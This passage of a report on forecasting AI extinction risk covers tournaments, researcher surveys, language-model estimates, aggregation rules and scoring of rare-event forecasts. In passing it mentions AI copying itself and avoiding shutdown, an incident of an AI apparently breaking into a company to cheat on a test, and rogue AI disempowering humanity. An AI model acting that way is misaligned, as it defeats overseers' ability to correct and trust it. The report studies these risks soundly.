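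0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, and years of progress without one would make the concerned experts worry less. On average, the answer would narrow the gap in a typical pair from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5 percent. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even after the participants learned what they expected to learn by 2030.

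The sceptics partly meet the third condition of the working standard, that something observable could show a number to be wrong. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them, but they said real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would. The Hugging Face attack ought to have raised their estimates somewhat, though how much depends on whether they would count breaking into a company to cheat on a test as seeking power.

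The concerned experts and the sceptics both gave about a 90 percent chance that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans at over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work, would arrive by 2100. They disagreed mainly about how long AI would then take to get far ahead of people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 among the concerned experts and 2450 among the sceptics.

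The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither group could show the other that its own reference class was the right one.

When Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to a thousand years and added further outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the groups nearly agreed, with a median of 30 percent among sceptics and 40 percent among concerned experts. Misuse or accidents could cause some of those outcomes, but the running example would fail on the sceptics' own estimate if strong rogue events made up more than one part in 3,000 of the 30 percent. A forecast of 0.12 percent by 2100 is therefore poor support for a claim about what will "eventually" happen. Many of the sceptics also thought their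 own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts asks many more people, but only once and without any discussion. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and in September 2026 it published the latest results, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them.

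Researchers in the survey estimated the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. This outcome is closer to a strong rogue event than extinction alone is, although it again includes misuse. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1 and 25 percent, so at least three quarters of the researchers put the risk at 1 percent or higher, which is at least 100 times the limit in the running example. LeCun's reported view is therefore unusual in his field, though it could still be right.

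In the 2023 survey, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Researchers' estimate of the risk doubled in a year or rose by about an eighth, depending on whether one uses the median or the mean.

Critics have worried that people who fear AI are more willing to take such a survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ*, mostly using the 2023 survey, in which 15 percent of those invited took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and offered $50 for taking part. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Even if everyone who quit or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5 percent. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very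 little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part to warn others about them.

None of this shows what the non-respondents think, and they are about 90 percent of those invited to the newest edition of the survey. For the median of everyone invited to be below 0.01 percent, more than half of the non-respondents would have to give a figure that low. At most a quarter of the respondents gave a figure below even 1 percent. That would be a remarkable difference between two groups of researchers who received the same vague email. A true median of 3 or 5 percent, instead of 10, is much more plausible than one below 0.01 percent.

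When people know the topic in advance, who chooses to take part can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard University gave a median between 40 and 60 percent when asked nearly the same question before it began. Surveys of researchers may also be biased toward lower estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that they may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The newest edition of the AI Impacts survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

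Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the question is framed. AI Impacts tests the effect of framing by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the question. One version covers only catastrophes that result from human inability to control AI, and another covers only the next 100 years. Both are narrower than the general question, so neither can have a higher probability. In 2023, however, the median answer was 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for one of the narrower versions. No one contradicted themselves, because each person answered only one version, but wording alone can evidently double the median in this survey.

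The survey has larger inconsistencies elsewhere. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts calls such forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. It values them mainly because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey shows that many do.

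The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In December 2024, 34 percent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said a slower pace would make them most optimistic. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure a change, but opinions may well have shifted.

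More recent numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, which in May and June 2026 answered questions about catastrophes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. That probability is 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An expert's overall figure therefore depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. Arvind Narayanan advises the panel and thinks it extremely valuable, but in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Sayash Kapoor stand by their criticism of existential risk estimates, which they find no more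 rigorous than in 2024.

Some experts refuse to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low, and a third group said people know far too little to estimate it. An average of the numbers would leave out that last group.

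### Odds and percentages

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public, in two different ways, how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. When people answered in percent, the median was 5 percent, or 1 in 20. When they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. The change in presentation lowered the estimate by a factor of roughly a million.

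The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the examples or the "1 in X" form made the difference. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader suggested testing them separately. One group would see very unlikely events but answer in percent, and another would see common events, such as a fair coin landing on tails, but answer as "1 in X". Another reader thought the form mattered, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. To that reader, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction feels low and a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, though they are the same.

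Nobody measured the effect on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to be smaller for them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A commenter replied that an effect of three orders of magnitude would be much smaller than six and would still transform the results. That much or less would be enough to rescue the running example. To reach 0.01 percent, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would need to fall by a factor of 38, the AI experts' 3 percent by a factor of 300, and the 10 percent from the AI Impacts survey by a factor of 1,000. These reductions are about a quarter, two fifths and half of the effect on the public, measured in orders of magnitude.

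AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write "5 percent" when they mean something tiny. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1. Many researchers also answered 10 or 50 percent, and it would be strange if they too meant something tiny. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest, although they had had more time to compare AI with other rare dangers. These are good reasons to doubt that all the answers would fall to tiny values, but they apply less well to people who answered 1 percent. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would provide the best evidence.

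The 0.01 percent claim is as open to this problem as the percentages are. The asteroid comparison that circulates with it makes people think of a very rare event, as the lightning example did. Someone who feels that the danger is real but remote might answer "1 percent" on a form that asks for percentages and "1 in 10,000" after thinking about asteroids. A percentage form may also draw people toward the range from 1 to 99. Seeing examples first doesn't make the low answers more trustworthy, because nobody has shown which form produces more accurate answers.

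Forecasters can test an estimate by stating it both as a percentage and as odds. Someone who says "1 percent" can ask whether they would also accept "1 in 100", and whether they think the event is 3,000 times as likely as dying by lightning. If their answer changes, they have a vague impression that no single number expresses well.

### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question word for word. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, the same as the researchers' median in December 2024, but their answers varied far less. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers spanned about 12 percentage points, compared with 70 for the researchers in the 2023 survey.

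Kauk also doubts that these are independent judgments. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18 percent of their explanations, and the way companies train models to behave probably shapes the answers too. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, which suggests that the models weren't working the number out from evidence.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors make extra opinions worthless. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

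n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth two independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about ten. The formula applies to humans as well, so at that correlation 1,489 researchers, the number who answered some version of the extinction question in December 2024, would also be worth about ten. However many people one asks, the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

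Human experts can share errors because they read the same famous arguments and are influenced by each other. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Deferring to peers may be sensible if they are well informed, but it means a community's agreement can rest on the work of a few people.

Two of Kauk's findings don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Rogue AI was the most likely cause in 88 percent of answers at the models' default settings, ahead of misuse, competition and careless organizations. Kauk leaves open whether newer models are beginning to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities. But the models are trained on texts that discuss rogue AI a great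 deal, and price is only a rough guide to capability.

### Combining the answers

Anyone who wants one number from a group has to choose a rule for combining the answers. Suppose five people estimate the probability of the same event at 0.01, 0.4, 3, 10 and 50 percent. The mean of their estimates is 12.7 percent and the median is 3 percent.

A third rule uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10 percent is 0.1/0.9, or odds of about 0.111. The geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root of their product:

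(0.0001 × 0.0040 × 0.0309 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0169.

Dividing 0.0169 by 1.0169 turns it back into a probability, 1.7 percent. The three rules respond very differently when one person becomes more extreme:

| Rule | Original five | 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 50% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7% | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.67% | 4.1% |

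The mean suits someone who thinks that one of the five is right, doesn't know which, and wants to place a bet. It is the same average over possible worlds that Bates's simulation required. But it barely changes if an answer moves from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, while a single high answer can dominate it. In a survey of 1,489 people, one person who said 15 percent, perhaps after misreading the question, would push the mean above 0.01 percent even if everybody else said zero.

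The geometric mean of odds gives very low answers as much weight as very high ones. If all five people learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, so it makes no difference whether they update before or after their answers are combined. But a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero, and some of the superforecasters did answer zero. An analyst would have to leave out the zeros or replace them with some tiny number, and that choice could determine the combined odds.

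The median avoids both problems by ignoring how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. That is sensible if those answers are mostly mistakes, but it loses useful information if someone who gave one of them knows something the others don't.

The mean is more than seven times the geometric mean of odds, although both use the same five estimates. The 3 and 0.38 percent from the tournament differ by a factor of eight. Two analysts who agree about AI could report figures almost that far apart just because they combined the same estimates differently.

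## Checking whether anyone is good at such forecasts

Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, so we can't use one to decide whether to put more trust in an expert who says 3 percent or a superforecaster who says 0.38 percent. Researchers instead check whether people who did well on questions that have already resolved hold different views about the distant future from those who did poorly.

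### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It scores participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

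The two groups reached that result by making different mistakes. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
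| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster technical change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

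How much the AI results should shift anyone's trust depends on whether they count as four pieces of evidence or one. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the outcomes were independent. But all four resulted from the rapid improvement of language models, so the right factor is between 4 and 65, probably nearer the low end.

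The AI results are evidence about how fast AI improves, but the groups also disagree about what happens afterwards. Superforecasters gave higher estimates of extinction when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. Those estimates suggest that correcting their view of progress might remove about half of the disagreement about extinction, measured in orders of magnitude. The AI results therefore give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates. LeCun has much less reason to change his, because he already accepts that machines will outsmart people.

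The study also compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations were all close to zero. The views of the most accurate quarter did not differ consistently from those of the least accurate quarter. So neither someone who defends 0.01 percent nor someone who defends 10 percent can claim that the better forecasters are on their side. But this is weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill, and that noise pushes a correlation towards zero even where a real one exists.

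Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat on many of the questions, which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The rules would do badly if the world were about to change abruptly, which is the case that matters for rogue AI. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

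In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who takes the tournament's risk estimates seriously to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', because trained forecasters had beaten specialists in earlier research. The results on the 38 questions don't support this preference, and those on AI favor the experts.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

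The questions about extinction involve small probabilities, so a forecaster's record on rare events would help most. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of such events.

Two rules are commonly used to score probability forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so higher scores are better. A forecast of 0 percent for an event that then happens scores minus infinity. Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

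Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better than G, each must answer on the order of 100 million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

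These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the noise in a score comes from luck, such as whether an event with a 40 percent chance happens. With different questions, one forecaster may be luckier than the other, and it takes a vast number of questions for this to even out. If F and G answer the same questions, they have the same luck, which mostly cancels when their scores are compared. They give identical answers on the 99 percent of questions where the true probability is above 1 percent, so any difference between their scores comes from the remaining questions.

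The following calculation is original to this report. Let ε be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01, and let p be the true probability of an event, where p < ε.

1. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by about ε − p. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(ε/p).
2. F's average advantage on such a question is therefore about (ε − p) − p ln(ε/p). Averaged over all values of p between 0 and ε, this is ε/2 − ε/4 = ε/4.
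3. The variance of the advantage comes almost entirely from the few events that happen. It is the average of p × (ln(ε/p))², which is also ε/4.
4. After n such questions, F's lead averages nε/4, with a standard deviation of √(nε/4). For a 95 percent chance that F is ahead, the average lead has to be z = 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

nε/4 = z√(nε/4), so n = 4z²/ε ≈ 1,100.

If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,100 questions are enough. In the original setup only one question in 100 is that rare, so the total is

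4z²/ε² ≈ 108,000,

or roughly 100,000. This is about a thousandth of the figure for separate questions. The same steps for the Brier score give 3z²/ε, or about 800 rare questions, which corresponds to about 81,000 questions in the original setup, instead of a trillion. These results are slightly too low, because only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen and the bell curve is a rough fit for so few. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400 rare questions, or 140,000 in all.

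Researchers can therefore detect overestimation of rare events by asking every forecaster the same thousand or so suitable questions. Fewer questions are enough to compare two forecasters who disagree widely. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and another gives 0.01 percent. If none of the events happens, that result was about 20 times as likely under the second forecaster's probabilities. If exactly one happens, that result was about 5 times as likely under the first forecaster's.

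Real forecasters also differ on ordinary questions, and that noise does not average out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5 percent of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50 percent to all the other questions, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. A second has no special skill on the rare events but is moderately good on the others, and gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1. The first forecaster's skill on rare events can't be seen in the overall score, so the rare questions need to be scored separately.

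Someone has to pick those questions before the outcomes are known. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the "forecaster's dilemma", which arises because people pay most attention to forecasts after a disaster such as the 2008 financial crisis. If people judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, someone who always predicts disaster looks more accurate than a skilled forecaster.

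Mistakes in recording outcomes can also reward the wrong forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that a forecaster can sometimes get a better logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting the true one. Suppose judges record the wrong outcome for one question in 200. They will then record events with a true probability of 0.01 percent as happening about 0.5 percent of the time, and a forecaster who said 1 percent will outscore one who correctly said 0.01 percent. Testing forecasts of very small probabilities therefore requires records with an error rate below those probabilities.

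The number of questions needed also grows as the probabilities shrink. To detect a forecaster who never goes below 0.01 percent, the limit in the running example, the formula requires about 108,000 questions, all on events rarer than that. People are unlikely to answer that many, but AI systems could. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI forecasters now do about as well as the median superforecaster on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes this, based partly on a small sample of the company's work for clients. Even if the institute is right, somebody would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes.

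A good record on a thousand rare events would also have to carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would, and the corrected calculation doesn't resolve their doubts. It does show that researchers can measure a tendency to inflate small probabilities, and a forecaster who inflates them for floods and coups would presumably do so for AI too.

### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with huge consequences, attacked forecasting tournaments more broadly in 2022. He and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade". They argued that people can't learn about extreme events from sports-like contests and should use extreme value theory instead. Slightly better forecasts of next year's temperature are of little use to someone who overlooks a 1 in 10,000 chance of a sudden 3-degree jump.

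In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that their program never claimed to estimate such extremes. American intelligence agencies paid for it to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon. The organizers chose events that experts had given a 10 to 90 percent chance, because questions with nearly certain answers are a poor test of skill. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the program's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of various competitors.

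Tetlock and his colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefits disappear. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* similarly notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is outside the range in which anyone has shown them to be good, and 0.01 percent is much further outside it.

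They reply that Taleb needs probabilities too. He accepts that some warnings of disaster are frivolous, and someone has to decide which. People have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If every such story justified a ban, anyone could block any technology by imagining a disaster. Anyone who dismisses a story as too far-fetched is judging that its probability is low, even if they don't give a number.

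Tetlock and colleagues use a rough model to illustrate how forecasting skill affects the trade-off between missed disasters and false alarms. In the model, superforecasters who catch 50 percent of real threats also raise false alarms in 16 percent of harmless cases, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99 percent of real threats, superforecasters have to accept false alarms in 90 percent of harmless cases, compared with 96 percent for ordinary forecasters. Forecasting skill therefore helps least when society must catch every threat, which is the situation Taleb cares about.

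Taleb and Tetlock had tried to settle the matter in a joint paper in 2013. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the two never finished it, partly because Tetlock didn't think "anti-fragility", Taleb's word for the ability to gain from shocks, could replace probabilities. Protecting institutions against every extreme risk is expensive, so governments have to choose, and Tetlock thinks they can't choose sensibly without some idea of which risks are more likely.

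Better scoring rules would only partly help. Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking about a whole range of outcomes, such as how many people a war would kill, and using rules that punish missed disasters more severely. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that no proper scoring rule can reliably tell a correct forecast of this kind from one that is wrong only about the extremes. They propose checking separately how often the outcome passes a high threshold and how far it goes beyond it. This requires outcomes beyond the threshold, which exist for rainfall, their example, but not for the loss of control over AI. Their result about scoring rules concerns forecasts of a quantity, so it doesn't contradict the calculation for F and G, who answer yes-or-no questions.

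### Do the estimates lean upward?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published risk estimates are too high, mainly because of who makes them. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and they can easily come to believe that the change will be terrible. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Forecasting as a hobby attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Election forecasters with a shared bias would discover it after a few elections, but nothing comparable corrects a bias about AI.

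Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, adds that the arguments people hear may be a biased sample. If worried people spend more time looking for arguments than unworried people do, most of the arguments in circulation will favor worry, even if everyone is honest. Sempere is criticizing estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070, and he still regards the risk as important. His argument is a good reason to lower estimates close to certainty, but the bias would have to be enormous to justify lowering an estimate from 10 percent to 0.01 percent.

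The tournament gives some support to the suspicion about experts, since many of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, but less to the suspicion about forecasters, since few of the superforecasters had. Both groups guessed too low on the questions about AI progress, where bias can be checked.

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring rules. The logarithmic score punishes a forecaster without limit for calling something impossible that then happens, so they argue that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should report its higher end. This doesn't follow. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 percent. The event then happens with a probability of

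0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.505%,

and reporting 0.505 percent gives the best expected score. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that the rules reward the mean of the range, but think that the median may be closer to what people mean by a belief. For decisions, though, the mean is the right number, for the same reason as in Bates's simulation. A forecaster who reports it is not exaggerating.

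Some scholars want to exaggerate forecasts on purpose, using scoring rules that penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose this, preferring to keep the forecasts honest and let policymakers decide how much extra weight a possible catastrophe deserves. They write that if politicians ignore any risk below 1 percent, researchers should educate the politicians rather than change the forecasts.

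Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. That may be fair in a debate about restricting AI, but a reader who wants to know the probability has to look for errors in both directions. The same kinds of selection can also make estimates too low. For example, people who think AI is dangerous may avoid building it, leaving the field to those who don't think so.

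Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone in this debate makes forecasts, including people who call the risk negligible. By giving a number, forecasters at least make clear what they mean, and they can revise it as news arrives. Forecasters on the site Metaculus collectively put the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles both for and against the prospect of an invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. Defenders add that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress should lose some credibility when they say that AI is mostly hype.

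This is a good reason to write numbers down, but it doesn't show that the numbers are unbiased. A crowd whose estimates are all ten times too high could still raise and lower them at the right moments. If so, changes in an estimate of AI risk may deserve more attention than its level.

Writing numbers down also makes it possible to catch contradictions before any catastrophe. Someone who puts strong rogue events at 0.01 percent might say that a certain warning sign would raise the figure to 10 percent. They must then give the sign itself a probability of at most

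0.01% / 10% = 0.1%.

If they give it 5 percent, their numbers imply a total of at least 0.5 percent. If several signs they called almost impossible occur within a few years, they have a bad track record on this subject. As far as public sources show, nobody has asked LeCun for such numbers.

### Predicting other people's predictions

Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to be scored, so *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring them immediately against each other. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two separate teams and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the truth is the natural answer to choose.

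Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could settle on any of several answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters who have to guess how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each answer is stable because anyone who changes theirs alone loses the prize. To rule out the lazy answers, the researchers assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

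The researchers tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes under Brier scoring. The reciprocal scoring group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group knew that accuracy would earn them nothing. The researchers measured errors in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower is better. The median error was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecasts, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group but still better than the control group.

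The method evidently makes people try harder, or at least more effectively, on questions about the next few weeks. On those questions they can look up past figures and have good reason to expect others to use the same ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this carries over to questions about AI, where there is little evidence to find and more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. The tournament supports their doubt. Its two groups never converged, so a participant couldn't assume that hard work would lead everyone to the same answer.

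The tournament's public medians have also given later forecasters numbers to converge on. Anyone who takes part in a similar contest can earn a good score by starting from 0.38 or 3 percent and adjusting a little. A participant who privately believes the probability is 0.0001 percent, or 40 percent, scores best by hiding that belief. If later tournaments produce a narrower range of estimates, the agreement may just show that people have read the earlier results. Estimates reached that way don't meet the second condition of the working standard, which requires similar numbers from people working separately.

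Karger and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They accept that a forecaster who thinks the others are biased has a reason to copy the bias, but answer that people with strong forecasting records are usually well calibrated. That is reassuring for elections and pandemics, but for AI risk it assumes the skill that researchers are trying to measure. In the 2022 paper, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call the method a silver standard and say that it deserves trust only where it also reduces noise or bias, or predicts real outcomes. They suggest asking for both kinds of forecast on the same question, so that researchers can compare them once the outcome is known.

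### What the 2030 questions can settle

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the organizers will pay the accuracy prizes for them only after that. Several concern AI and its effects on the economy: the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, clean energy, the use of nuclear weapons, and international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

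One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. Humanity's survival to 2030 would also be almost no evidence for either group, because both expect it.

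The 2030 results will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views on long-term risk from people who forecast well over three. A clear pattern would be the first evidence from this tournament that one camp forecasts more accurately. But most of the questions are about how fast technology advances and how the economy responds, and none of the AI questions the institute lists is about whether people stay in control of AI.

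## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster who puts a disaster at one in a billion usually has an argument for the number, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that for very small probabilities, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the number itself. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

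P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its reasoning holds. Suppose a report puts this probability at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the probability of disaster, a thousand times the reported figure, so if the disaster did happen, a mistake in the report would be by far the most likely explanation.

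The same applies when experts call a disaster impossible. They mean that P(X | A) is zero, which does nothing to the second term.

The correction hardly matters for moderate estimates, because a small chance of a flaw might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent, or to slightly less than 10 percent. But an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go any lower, so nearly any doubt about the argument raises it.

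### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. A model applies a theory to a particular case, and it can leave out something important even when the theory is right. Calculations can also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

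To get a rough idea of P(not A), Ord and colleagues borrow error rates from other kinds of work:

| Error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retraction of a biomedical paper | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1–1% (estimate) |
| Wrong dose of a drug in hospital | 1–2% |
| Flawed statistical result in *Nature* or the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
| Error in a spreadsheet in real use | about 88% |

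None of these figures is quite the rate we want. Journals retract a paper only if somebody notices the flaw, so serious flaws must be more common than retractions. But the 11 percent is mostly rounding and copying errors, few of which would overturn a conclusion. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, uses these studies to suggest a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that a physics safety report is in error. One in 10 seems too pessimistic if "in error" means that the conclusion no longer follows. Ord and colleagues treat 1 in 1,000 as a rather optimistic chance of error for a scientific argument that looks solid.

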